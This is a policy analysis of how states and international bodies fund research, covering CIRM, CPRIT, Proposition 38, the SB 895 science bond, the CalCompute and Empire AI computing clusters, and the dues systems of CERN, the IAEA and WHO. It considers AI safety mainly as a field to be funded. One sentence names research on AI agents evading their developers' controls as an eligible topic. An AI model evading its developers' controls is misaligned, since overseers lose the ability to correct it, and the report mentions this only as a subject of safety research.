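In 2004, 59% of California voters approved $3 billion in bonds to create and fund the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM). President George W. Bush had restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, and supporters wanted the state to pay for it instead.

Opponents sued in 2005, arguing that CIRM was spending public money outside the state's control and that its board members had conflicts of interest. The institute won at every stage, but the state couldn't sell its bonds normally while their legality was in doubt. Philanthropists bought $45 million of notes, accepting that they might never get the money back, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger approved a $150 million state loan. The lawsuits ended in May 2007, when California's Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The state sold the first regular bonds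 that October, almost three years after the vote.

The concern about conflicts of interest had some basis, because the measure gave many of the 29 board seats to universities and research institutes that were likely to apply for grants. Scientists from outside California reviewed the applications, and members couldn't vote on awards to their own institutions, but the board still decided which fields to fund and how much to spend on each.

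In 2012, the Institute of Medicine, a scientific body that advises the US government, reviewed CIRM at CIRM's own request and expense. The review praised CIRM's research programme but found that too many board members represented organisations that benefited from its money. It recommended a majority of independent members and a clearer separation between the board's oversight and CIRM's daily management. In 2013, the board agreed that members from institutions eligible for grants would stop voting on any grants. They kept their seats because changing the board's membership required a change in the law.

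By 2019, CIRM was running out of money and had stopped accepting most new applications. In 2020, voters approved another $5.5 billion, with 51% in favour (Zimmer, *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency*). CIRM would have had to wind down if a little more than one voter in a hundred had voted no instead of yes.

The second bond has since protected CIRM from federal cuts. The Times of San Diego reported in 2026 that the institute was awarding money at a record pace, partly because the Trump administration has no control over its budget. Its medical results have come more slowly. According to GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group, the FDA first approved a CIRM-funded therapy in March 2026, about 21 years after the institute began. The therapy treats a very rare immune disorder in children.

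### The cancer institute in Texas

Texas voters authorized $3 billion in bonds for the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) in 2007. The authorization is in the state constitution, but the legislature has to appropriate the proceeds in each two-year budget.

In 2012, the institute approved about $20 million without a scientific review for a project to turn cancer research into businesses. Its chief scientific officer, the Nobel laureate Alfred Gilman, resigned in protest, and dozens of outside reviewers left. The institute then disclosed that it had awarded $11 million to a Dallas company, Peloton Therapeutics, although no outside expert had reviewed the company's application.

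CPRIT stopped making new awards in December 2012 at the request of the state's political leaders. The next month, the state auditor reported that CPRIT had made three awards, worth about $56 million in total, without required reviews. Prosecutors charged a former official over the Peloton grant, and a jury acquitted him in 2014.

The legislature passed reforms in 2013 and let the institute resume in October. The new law replaced the oversight committee, required two-thirds of the new committee to approve each award, and required a compliance officer to check that the award had followed the rules. In 2019, 64% of voters approved another $3 billion.

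| | CIRM (California) | CPRIT (Texas) |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 2004, 59% in favour | 2007, 61% in favour |
| First authorization | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Second vote | 2020, 51% in favour | 2019, 64% in favour |
| Second authorization | $5.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Yearly borrowing limit | $350 million, later $540 million | $300 million |
| Legislature's control of bond proceeds | No new appropriation needed | Appropriation every two years |
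| Main interruption | Lawsuits delayed regular bond sales until 2007 | No new awards from December 2012 to October 2013 |

Texas gave its institute less protection than California gave CIRM, which made the Texas institute easier to fix. Texas lawmakers controlled its next budget, so they could insist on reforms before grants resumed. California's lawmakers had much less leverage, and the main problem the Institute of Medicine identified at CIRM remained after its review.

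Peloton's research led to belzutifan, which the FDA approved in 2021 for tumours caused by a rare inherited disease. That doesn't excuse the missing review, since the institute couldn't have known in 2010 that the company would succeed.

Texas used general revenue instead of bonds for its next research institute. In November 2025, more than two-thirds of voters approved the Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas with $3 billion in funding, of which it may spend up to $300 million a year. A lawsuit challenging the election over the state's voting machines delayed the institute's launch. Texas had a large budget surplus and could avoid interest by paying in cash, but most states rarely have $3 billion to spare.

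### Proposition 38 and its main beneficiary

Gary Michelson, a retired surgeon who made a fortune from medical inventions, wrote Proposition 38 and gave $45 million to the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters approve Prop. 38 medical research bond measure*. He also co-founded the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy, affiliated with the University of California, Los Angeles. Half the bond money, about $4.2 billion, will go to a single institute that the state health department selects, and critics say that only Michelson's qualifies.

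The measure doesn't name an institute, but its criteria are extremely specific. According to GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*, the institute must:

- have existed by January 1, 2025, with immunology as its founding purpose;
- have had an agreement by the same date with a University of California campus whose hospitals handle more than 35,000 admissions and 3.5 million outpatient visits a year;
- have owned or leased a research site of at least 200,000 square feet by January 1, 2026;
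- have identified at least $250 million in donations or fundraising commitments;
- have secured at least $50 million for a vaccine programme and another $50 million for research on the body's microbes.

A new institute can't meet the 2025 deadlines, however good its scientists are. The health department can relax the criteria only if it finds no qualified institute willing to accept the money. The department has 90 days after the measure takes effect to choose an institute and sign an agreement with it.

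The other half will fund competitive grants, but only for institutions that have a seat on the council awarding them. The seven University of California campuses on the council's executive committee will choose 10 to 15 other members from universities and non-profit institutes. Members can't vote on grants to their own employers. But the council must confer with the selected institute before making its final decisions, and each grant recipient must offer that institute a chance to collaborate. This leaves more room for conflicts of interest than CIRM's first board had, because the selected institute, which is the largest recipient, will also influence the other grants.

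Public scrutiny of the selected institute will be limited. It has to publish annual reports and pay for independent audits, but the measure exempts it from the state's public records, open meetings and political ethics laws. The health department will review the institute's funding agreement every five years and can end it only for serious failures.

California Secretary of State (2026) lists $11,990 for the opposing committee through October 22 and $58.2 million for the largest supporting committee.

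Robert Kaplan, a health researcher at Stanford University who helped lead the opposition, wanted open competition among institutions and fields, according to CBS News' *California voters pass Prop. 38, authorizing state bonds for immunology medical research*. His objection applies equally to AI safety, because few organisations do the work and a founder could write criteria that look like ordinary quality standards but exclude everyone else.

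California's Legislative Analyst estimated that repaying the bonds would cost $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years, according to the California Secretary of State's *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research*. The total would be $10 billion to $12 billion. Muchnik and Brumer (2026) report an earlier estimate of about $500 million a year for 25 years, or $12.5 billion. Inflation reduces the value of later payments, so the real cost of borrowing is smaller than these totals suggest. After adjusting for inflation, the analyst estimated that borrowing would cost about 10% more than paying upfront. The annual payments would take about 0.25% of the General Fund.

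Supporters claimed that the bond would pay for itself because the state will receive 10% of what research institutions earn from licensing discoveries. Licensees must normally pay the institution at least 10% of gross revenue, so the state would get 1% of sales at the minimum rate. At that rate, repaying $10 billion would take $1 trillion in sales. Keytruda, the best-selling cancer immunotherapy, had sales of about $29.5 billion in 2024. A drug that successful would bring the state roughly $295 million a year at the minimum royalty, around half the annual debt payment, and only after years of development. Higher royalties or several successful drugs would help, but taxpayers will probably pay most of the cost.

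### SB 895 and AI safety research

California's next research bond would cover many more fields. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 895 on September 30, 2026, placing a $7.5 billion bond on the March 7, 2028, ballot. If voters approve it, a new state agency, the California Foundation for Science and Health Research, will award the money.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill in response to federal research cuts. It began at $23 billion and had fallen to $12 billion when the Senate approved it in May, according to his office's *Senate Passes Science Bond by Senator Wiener*. The bill missed the deadline for the November 2026 ballot because lawmakers worried about a competing housing bond and the cost of replacing other federal funds, La Nación's *$7.5B plan for California science agency free from Trump’s influence* reported. In August, a key Assembly committee wanted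 only $5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters would decide on a $7.5-billion science bond to fund state research*. Legislative leaders and Newsom's office settled on $7.5 billion and a later election. LegiScan's *CA SB895* (2026) records final votes of 67–6 in the Assembly and 28–9 in the Senate.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 895* (2026) does not mention artificial intelligence, but its list of eligible fields includes "emerging technologies", alongside medicine, public health, climate, wildfire prevention, agriculture and earthquakes. The list is open-ended, so the foundation can also fund fields that aren't on it.

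AI safety research could therefore qualify in more than one way. A study of how AI agents evade their developers' controls would fit under emerging technologies. Research on whether models help people make biological weapons might also count as public health, which includes detecting new health threats.

The bill also covers economic sectors that the state's development plan labels "Bet" or "Accelerate". GO-Biz's *Governor Newsom unveils new economic framework to help create more jobs, faster* defines a "Bet" sector as an emerging one with significant investment or high strategic importance. AI fits that description well, but a programme meant to help an industry grow may fund product improvements over research on the products' dangers.

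Eligibility wouldn't guarantee funding for AI safety research. The foundation must give priority to research that lost federal funding and to work that promotes economic growth and good jobs. An AI safety project that lost a National Science Foundation grant would have a strong claim, but a new field with few cancelled grants would start at a disadvantage.

A 15-member council would set more detailed priorities and choose the grants, based partly on peer review. The governor would appoint the foundation's director and nine of the council members, a majority, so the next governor's views on AI could influence the grants more than the wording of the bill does.

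Of the $7.5 billion, the bill sets aside $1 billion for university buildings, at least $250 million for turning research into products, and at least $750 million for ambitious projects like those of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The foundation can spend up to $225 million on administration. If it spends that full amount and only the minimums on product development and ambitious projects, about $5.3 billion will remain for other research.

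AI safety could compete for that money and for the DARPA-style projects. A 1% share of the whole bond, spread over ten years, would provide $7.5 million a year, less than CAISI's current appropriation. A 5% share would provide $37.5 million, but the field would have to compete with research on cancer, wildfires and other problems that voters know much better. The University of California alone received nearly $5 billion in federal research funding in fiscal 2025, according to La Nación, so replacing even part of the lost federal grants could use up the bond quickly.

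Private research companies could also apply for grants, unlike under Proposition 38. A well-funded AI developer might therefore win public money for safety work it could afford without a grant. The council could prevent this by favouring universities and non-profits or requiring companies to match their grants.

Recipients would have to publish their results free of charge and share their data with other researchers, which would help outsiders check safety claims. The bill lets researchers withhold data if releasing it could harm national security. Tests of cyberattacks or biological weapons would probably need this exception.

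SB 895 would also be easier to amend than Proposition 38. Lawmakers could change its allocations by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, with the governor's signature, as long as the change furthered the bill's purpose. For example, they could reserve a share for AI safety after voters approved the bond.

Even if voters approve the bond, the first grants may not come until 2029, because the council must first write rules on access to inventions and will have up to a year to do so.

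### Salaries, computers and long-term debt

Kaplan argued in the voter guide for Proposition 38 that states normally borrow for roads, schools and other things that last for decades and have predictable benefits. Research, he said, may take decades to help anyone or may never produce anything useful. He suggested Wiener's proposed research agency as a better option, although Wiener's bill also relies on borrowing.

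California law generally follows the same principle, limiting state bond proceeds to physical assets such as buildings and equipment unless a bond measure makes an exception. Proposition 38 waives the limit. SB 895 states that it will pay for research staff, but its waiver mentions only the operation and maintenance of facilities. An opponent could use that gap to challenge grants that pay salaries. The bill's explicit permission to fund research would be a strong defence, but CIRM's early years show that even an unsuccessful lawsuit can delay funding.

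AI safety research is a particularly poor fit for long-term debt. Most of the money goes to salaries and computing power, and advanced computers can become outdated within about five years. For a loan with equal annual payments,

yearly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where P is the amount borrowed, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 4.5% interest, a state would pay the following for $100 million of computers.

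| Way of paying | Yearly payment | Total paid | Still owed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year loan | $7.7 million | $153.8 million | $82.6 million |
| Five-year loan | $22.8 million | $113.9 million | Nothing |
| Cash | $100 million, once | $100 million | Nothing |

With the 20-year loan, the state would still owe most of the price when the computers needed replacing. If it took out another $100 million, 20-year loan every five years to replace them, it would be repaying four loans at once by the sixteenth year. It would then be paying $30.8 million a year for only one set of useful computers.

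Salaries raise a similar problem. A researcher hired in 2029 might spend a year testing a model that nobody uses by 2032, while taxpayers would still be paying for the work in the 2040s. By contrast, a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems could be useful for decades, and preventing a catastrophe would also benefit the people who repay the debt. But it is hard to predict which projects will have lasting value, and much of a testing institute's work is routine.

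Borrowing makes more sense if the research is urgent and the legislature won't fund it any other way. A state that expects the most important work to happen within ten years might reasonably pay interest to start sooner. But it should repay what it borrows for computers and salaries over about five years, and save longer loans for buildings, secure laboratories and electrical equipment. SB 895 reserves only $1 billion of its $7.5 billion for building and modernizing research facilities, the spending that best suits a 20-year loan.

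## State-owned computing for researchers

Much of an AI safety grant can go to computing time, so a state can also support the research by supplying the computers. California has a law for a public cluster called CalCompute but has not funded it. New York has committed several hundred million dollars to a similar project, Empire AI. Neither state has promised safety researchers a share of the machines.

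### What researchers would do with the chips

Researchers can run some safety experiments without special hardware, by sending questions to a company's model over the internet and studying its answers. But to examine a model's internal calculations, or test whether retraining removes its safeguards, they need a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough chips to run it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. Retraining it can take many more.

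At $2 per chip-hour, a $200,000 grant buys 100,000 chip-hours, enough to run 64 chips for about nine weeks. With a public cluster, the researcher applies for hours instead of dollars, and the cluster's owner pays for the machines, electricity and staff.

### What the CalCompute law requires

State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He included it again in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. Most of SB 53 concerns the safety frameworks and incident reports that frontier developers must produce. A single section of the Government Code covers CalCompute. It creates a temporary consortium inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to write a plan for a computing cluster, but does not order anyone to build one.

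The plan must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", people to operate it, and people to train and help its users. The state therefore couldn't satisfy the law just by renting time from Amazon or Google. The staffing requirement is useful because a law that covered only the machines would leave out much of the cost of running them.

The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within the University of California, but it isn't required to place it there. If the university hosts the cluster, it may accept private donations for it. The section doesn't restrict who can donate, so an AI developer could give chips to a cluster that researchers use to test the developer's models. The section also doesn't bar partnerships with technology companies, though the consortium would have to describe any proposed partnerships in its report.

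The consortium has 14 seats, and its members receive expenses but no pay. The GovOps secretary appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from public-interest groups. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027. In it, the consortium must estimate the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, suggest possible funding sources, and recommend who should run and use the cluster. The consortium dissolves once it delivers the report, so it could not argue for the project in later budgets.

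The last clause, which has mattered most so far, keeps the whole section from taking effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. The clause sets no minimum, so enough to cover the members' expenses would apparently do. That appropriation would pay only for a plan, and the legislature would have to decide separately to build the cluster, then probably decide again each year to keep it running.

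### The missing appropriation

California does not appear to have appropriated any money for CalCompute in its 2026–27 budget. Daniel Romo, who directs an independent group working on the project, told StateScoop that the state left it out during the May budget review (*California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026). The California Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) doesn't mention it in its summary of the final budget either. The Senate's plan for the year ruled out major new ongoing commitments, which would include a cluster with permanent running costs.

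Lawmakers amended the budget on September 1. The amending bill, the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), includes a $17 million GovOps item, all of which goes to named charities and leadership programmes. It also gives the governor's business office $30 million for quantum technology and deep space research. Legislators evidently found money for new technology in a tight year, but they spent it on other fields.

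Without an appropriation, nobody could appoint the consortium. All 14 seats were empty in May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign by University of California students, alumni and faculty. The coalition then decided to do the consortium's work itself. Romo said GovOps gave its "blessing" to a volunteer consortium, which includes researchers from seven California universities and people from Empire AI. The volunteers plan to deliver a report by the statutory deadline.

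Their resources are tiny. CalCompute, the non-profit named after the project, asked donors for $3,700 for AI tools to help with research and writing and $10,000 to rent computing power. It planned to finish its analysis of costs and funding in September 2026. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* had listed that analysis as in progress in the spring.

The volunteers' report could persuade legislators, but it won't have the official standing of the one the law describes. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee have not chosen any of the volunteers, so the labour and public-interest groups have lost their guaranteed seats. GovOps is also not currently required to submit a report, although the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, in the state's register of required reports, still lists the January date. If lawmakers fund the section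 in the next budget, it will take effect after its deadline has passed, and they will probably need to set a new one.

Newsom leaves office in early January, and his successor must propose a budget by January 10, nine days after the volunteers' report is due. A request for CalCompute is therefore more likely to enter the revised budget in May.

Echelman (2026) reported in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some colleges were building their own data centres and AI products, and that the University of California and the community colleges were discussing more. These projects could give some safety researchers the chips they need. They could also weaken the case for CalCompute, the state's plan, or leave researchers at charities and smaller colleges without access.

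### Empire AI in New York

New York began by funding a research computing program rather than planning one. Governor Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and the legislature funded it that spring. Of the initial $400 million, the state was to provide up to $275 million: $250 million in capital grants and $25 million over ten years through the State University of New York. The member institutions and private donors, including the Simons Foundation and the financial-data entrepreneur Tom Secunda, pledged the other $125 million. In 2025 the state added $90 million in capital, and the total commitment passed $500 million.

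The Empire AI Consortium, a non-profit corporation, runs the project for its members. It began with Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. The University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and Mount Sinai's medical school joined later. The computers are at the University at Buffalo. The first, Alpha, opened in late 2024 with 96 H100 chips, less than a year after Hochul's proposal. Its successor, Beta, was designed to use 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

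Empire AI is harder to abandon than a purely state-run cluster because ten member institutions have their own money in it and would have a reason to keep it going if New York withdrew. But the state's contribution is mostly capital. The $25 million through the state university averages $2.5 million a year, which would cover little of the cost of running a large cluster, so the members have to provide most of the operating money.

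Researchers get access to Empire AI through its member institutions. A safety researcher at Columbia can apply for time, while one at an independent non-profit would normally need a partner at a member university. Empire AI's purpose is research for the public good, which could include AI safety, but its funding doesn't appear to reserve any money or chip-hours for it. Assessments under New York's RAISE Act could not fund this research, because they can pay only for administering the act.

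### What a cluster costs to run and replace

Neither project has a published long-term budget that separates electricity, staff and replacement costs, so this section uses a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 H100 chips in 128 servers as an example. Nvidia has released faster chips since it introduced the H100 in 2022, but the H100's price and power needs are well known. The coalition estimates that the pilot of NAIRR, the federal research computing programme, has about five times as much computing power as this cluster.

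Eight-chip H100 servers have sold for roughly $300,000, so the 128 servers would cost about $38 million. Networking, storage and installation could bring the total to $50 million. Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for each server. If the machines ran at that level all year, and cooling added 30%, they would use about 15 million kilowatt-hours. Large customers in California pay around 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the national industrial average.

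| Yearly cost | $ million | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | 3.0 | 15 million kilowatt-hours at 20 cents |
| Staff | 3.0 | 15 people at $200,000 each, including benefits |
| Repairs and support contracts | 2.5 | 5% of the purchase price |
| Saving for replacement | 10.0 | $50 million spread over five years |
| **Total** | **18.5** | |

Repairs are a constant expense in a cluster this size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty chips during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, 1,024 chips would cause just over one interruption a week.

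The National Science Foundation has faced similar running costs. It awarded $60 million to build Frontera, a general scientific supercomputer that opened at the University of Texas in 2019, and planned to spend about another $60 million on five years of operation. That is about 20% of the purchase price each year. In the example, annual running costs without the replacement savings are $8.5 million, or 17% of the purchase price.

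Saving for replacement machines is the largest expense and the easiest to leave out. A single appropriation of $100 million would buy the cluster and run it for a little under six years, after which the machines would be old and the money spent. Over ten years, with one replacement, the cluster would cost about $185 million, or $18.5 million a year. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need about $460 million to cover that.

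A university could keep its chips for seven or eight years instead of five, but repairs become more frequent as chips age, and the larger models that developers release each take up more of the cluster. The building would be a separate expense of at least $17 million, based on a common industry estimate of $10 million or more per megawatt. If voters approve the California science bond in 2028, it could help pay for the building.

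Renting chips might be cheaper than owning them. If researchers used the state's chips 80% of the time, they would get about 7.2 million chip-hours a year at a cost of $2.58 each. Renting the same hours would cost $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour and $21.5 million at $3. The volunteers in California intend to calculate the break-even point between renting and owning, which the state should know before it commits to the "fully owned" platform in SB 53.

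### A surcharge on safety verification

In a report published on November 16, 2026, GovOps recommended a publicly owned cluster, CalCompute, where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. StateScoop reports that GovOps would fund it with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state would approve to assess AI systems.

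The surcharge might raise very little under current law. California's new auditing laws do not require developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. GovOps wants to make independent testing compulsory, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), and the funding plan depends heavily on that change.

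The surcharge rate would also matter. A 10% surcharge would raise $18.5 million only if developers spent $185 million a year on verification. That level of spending is well within the range Koivula and Tlaie propose for their pooled fund, but it would be a very large market for an industry that California has just begun to regulate.

A surcharge might also count as a tax. Since 2010 California's constitution has treated most state charges as taxes, with listed exceptions such as charges that cover the reasonable cost of a service to the payer. A surcharge that pays for university researchers' computers may not fit an exception, and the legislature would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to impose it.

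### What ownership protects

Owning the machines gives researchers some protection in a bad budget year. If the state rented the same computing for $14.4 million a year and the appropriation lapsed, access would stop when the contract ran out. An owned cluster could keep running on $8.5 million, because its managers could postpone saving for replacements. They could do this for a year or two without much harm, but each postponed contribution would leave less money for the next purchase.

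The state would also find it hard to take the machines back from the University of California, because the constitution gives the university's Board of Regents broad independence from the legislature. But lawmakers could still cut the money that keeps the cluster running. CalMatters' *Newsom's final budget sends more than a billion dollars* (2026) notes that California guarantees schools and community colleges around 40% of the General Fund but guarantees its public universities no share. The 2026–27 budget restored more than $100 million that lawmakers had cut from the two university systems a year earlier. When cuts threaten salaries and student places, a university could easily decide to put off buying chips.

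State ownership does not reserve a cluster's computing time for safety research. Managers can give more time to medical or climate projects without moving any money, so the change would not show up in a budget. SB 53 does little to prevent this. It calls for a cluster that advances AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the two aims it spells out are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill (2025) described CalCompute as supporting "AI research and safety testing", but the enacted section does not mention testing. Romo supports independent testing but told StateScoop that it was "such a small aspect" of what his group wants from public computing.

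A legislature could fix this cheaply by reserving hours. In the example, 10% of the cluster's working time would be about 718,000 chip-hours a year, worth $1.4 million at $2 an hour, or roughly seven grants of $200,000. Britain did something similar in 2023, when it promised its new AI Safety Institute priority access to a new national network of research computers.

Reserved hours on state-owned chips would help most with research on models whose weights are public. Leading developers keep the weights of many of their most capable models private, and a researcher with 1,000 chips still can't inspect them without the developer's permission. Compulsory verification might open those models to approved auditors, but university researchers would probably need a separate right of access.

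## Assessed dues and voluntary pledges in international research

California's legislature could leave CalCompute unfunded by omitting it from a budget. When several governments fund a programme together, the others can keep it going if one drops out. They can share the cost through assessed contributions, which each member owes under an agreed formula, or through voluntary contributions, which each donor can stop. Most international bodies use both. Assessed contributions usually give a body steadier income and more control over its own work, but no international body can force a government to pay.

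### How dues and pledges work

A body that charges dues collects its money in five steps:

1. The head of the organisation proposes a budget, and the member states vote on it, often by a two-thirds majority.
2. A formula divides the total among the members. Many bodies adapt the United Nations scale, which starts from each country's share of world income, gives discounts to poor and heavily indebted countries, and lets no country's share exceed 22%.
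3. The organisation bills each member. The IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, requires payment within 30 days of its request or by the first day of the year, whichever is later.
4. Each government finds the money at home. In the United States, Congress has to appropriate it.
5. A member that falls far enough behind can lose its vote. At the UN, this happens when its debt reaches two full years of dues.

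The fourth step means that dues still depend on national budget politics. Dues are a legal obligation, so a legislature that refuses to pay them breaks a promise to other governments. This makes refusing politically harder, but some governments still refuse. By December 2025, the UN's members owed it $1.586 billion, and only 145 of 193 had paid that year's dues in full, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). Turkmenportal (2026) reported that the United States owed the regular budget about $2.2 billion in early February 2026, over 95% of all unpaid dues.

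The members decide together how to spend their dues when they approve the budget, so no country can reserve its share for a favourite project.

With voluntary funding, the organisation publishes what it needs and asks for pledges, often at a conference. Each donor chooses a sum and can sign an agreement that names the project, the place and the deadline. A donor that stops giving does not lose voting rights. While it gives, it has much more control than it would under assessed dues, because it can refuse to pay for work it dislikes.

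### When the largest member leaves

Suppose a research fund spends $500 million a year and uses the UN scale. A member assessed at 22%, the US rate, owes $110 million. If it leaves, the remaining members have been paying $390 million between them and must now find $500 million. Each must pay 500 ÷ 390 times its old dues, or about 28% more. In general, if the departing member's share is *s*, the others' dues rise by

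s ÷ (1 − s)

The alternative is to accept the gap and cut the research by 22%.

The ceiling on any one country's share makes the first option harder. China's rate on the UN scale is about 20%, so its dues would rise from $100 million to $128 million, above the $110 million the ceiling allows. If the members kept the ceiling, every other member would have to pay 34% more.

| Member | Dues at the start ($ million) | After the exit, no ceiling ($ million) | After the exit, 22% ceiling ($ million) |
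|---|---|---|---|
| Departing member (22%) | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| China (20%) | 100 | 128 | 110 |
| United Kingdom (4%) | 20 | 26 | 27 |
| All others (54%) | 270 | 346 | 363 |
| **Total** | **500** | **500** | **500** |

Few governments could budget for an increase of that size in a single year. A reserve of three months' spending, or $125 million, would give them time by covering the whole gap for a little over a year.

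### CERN's treaty dues

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, relies on dues more than most international bodies. Its members paid 1,227.5 million Swiss francs in 2025, about 85% of its revenue, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Much of the rest came from sales, donations, an internal tax on staff pay, and countries with a lesser form of membership.

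CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote on the Council, which adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. Each member's share depends on its average net national income over the latest three years for which figures are available, and the Council can cap any member's share of a programme's cost. For 2026, CERN lists dues of 251.9 million francs for Germany (20.4%), 185.7 million for the United Kingdom (15.1%) and 2.1 million for Estonia (0.2%).

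A member can't vote if it owes more than the current and previous years' dues combined, unless the Council accepts that the cause was beyond its control. Two-thirds of all members can also expel a country that breaks its obligations.

The exit rule may protect the budget more than either penalty does. A country that wants to leave must give written notice, and its departure takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A country that gave notice at any point in 2027 would owe dues through December 2028, so the remaining members would have at least 12 months to adjust.

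A new member must also pay toward what the others have already built, and the Council sets the amount. Slovenia, which became a full member in June 2025, owed a special contribution of 4.1 million francs, 1.25 times its normal yearly dues. A country that left and wanted to return could face a similar charge, which gives members a further reason to stay.

CERN's recent funding shocks have been small. In November 2024 it ended its cooperation with Russian institutes because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had only been an observer, so CERN lost no member's dues. But CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year for running experiments, plus 50 million francs' worth of equipment and other contributions that Russia had planned to provide over several years, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

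Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, has been unable to pay in full since 2022. Each year the Council has waived the missing sum and divided it among the full members in proportion to their dues, most recently in a resolution (CERN, 2026). The amount for 2026 was just over 1 million francs. Germany's share is about 209,000 francs, too little to test whether members would cover a serious loss. If Germany left, the others would have to pay about 26% more.

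Spain left CERN in 1969, partly over the cost, and returned in 1983. The laboratory survived, but Spain was a much smaller contributor than Germany is today. CERN's record is therefore good evidence that dues can support research for decades among countries that broadly agree on its purpose, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the largest contributor came to oppose the research.

### Unpaid dues at the nuclear agency

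In 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency received €423.3 million of its €724.1 million in revenue, or 58%, from dues, according to its accounts. Dues rose by 2% that year, while voluntary monetary contributions fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%.

A year later the problem was unpaid dues. Members still owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, nearly a third of the amount billed for 2025. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, called the increase in unpaid dues "unprecedented" in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. Another EEAS statement, *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*, responded to a warning from the agency's director general that the money for operations would last only until mid-August. At that point more than half the members hadn't paid, including some of the largest.

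The agency has a reserve for late payments, the Working Capital Fund. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* shows that members have discussed making it bigger. A bigger reserve helps if governments pay late, but it can't replace dues they never pay.

Members have also held the regular budget to "zero nominal growth", which freezes it in cash terms. At 2.5% inflation, five years of this policy would cut the agency's purchasing power by about 12%. According to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an article from a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, the agency responded by relying more on voluntary money, which governments gave to the programmes they considered vital. Some of the governments that refused to raise the shared budget therefore gained more influence over how the agency spent its money.

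The IAEA funds some of its work through a compromise between dues and donations. Its Technical Cooperation Fund helps poorer countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and other fields. Members agree on a target for the fund, €98 million for 2027, and each gets a suggested share that it doesn't have to pay. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from a research centre in Vienna, calls these payments "assessed voluntary contributions". G77 (2026), a group of developing countries, has complained that the amount is too low and asked for resources that are "assured and predictable".

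### The World Health Organization and the US withdrawal

The World Health Organization (WHO) decided to rely more on dues shortly before it lost its largest payer. In 2020–21, dues covered only 16% of its approved budget. In 2022 its members agreed to raise them gradually to 50% of the core budget by 2030–31, as PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* reported. They have since approved a 20% increase for each of the two-year budgets that began in 2024 and 2026, according to WHO (2025).

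The members wanted this change largely because donors controlled so much of the spending. In 2022–23, donors tightly earmarked 87% of their voluntary contributions for particular programmes and deadlines, according to WHO. In 2025, WHO still had much flexibility over only 8% of the $2.5 billion in voluntary money that supported its programme budget, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026). Chronic conditions such as heart disease remained underfunded because few donors chose them.

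President Trump announced on January 20, 2025, that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). The country had given WHO $1.284 billion over 2022–23. Under a 1948 agreement, it had to give a year's notice and pay its dues in full before leaving. *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that it served out the notice period but left $260.6 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. WHO's members have no practical means of collecting the debt. Its legal officer called the timing and manner of the withdrawal an "open question" for the members.

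WHO cut its 2026–27 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and reduced its posts by about 22%. It was still about $1 billion short in January 2026.

The dues were the smaller part of the loss. The US had also planned to give $490.3 million voluntarily for 2024–25, almost twice what it owed in dues. If WHO had already raised half its money through dues, it would have had a stronger legal claim to the missing sum and more freedom to move the remaining money to its most urgent work, but it might have been no better at getting the US to pay.

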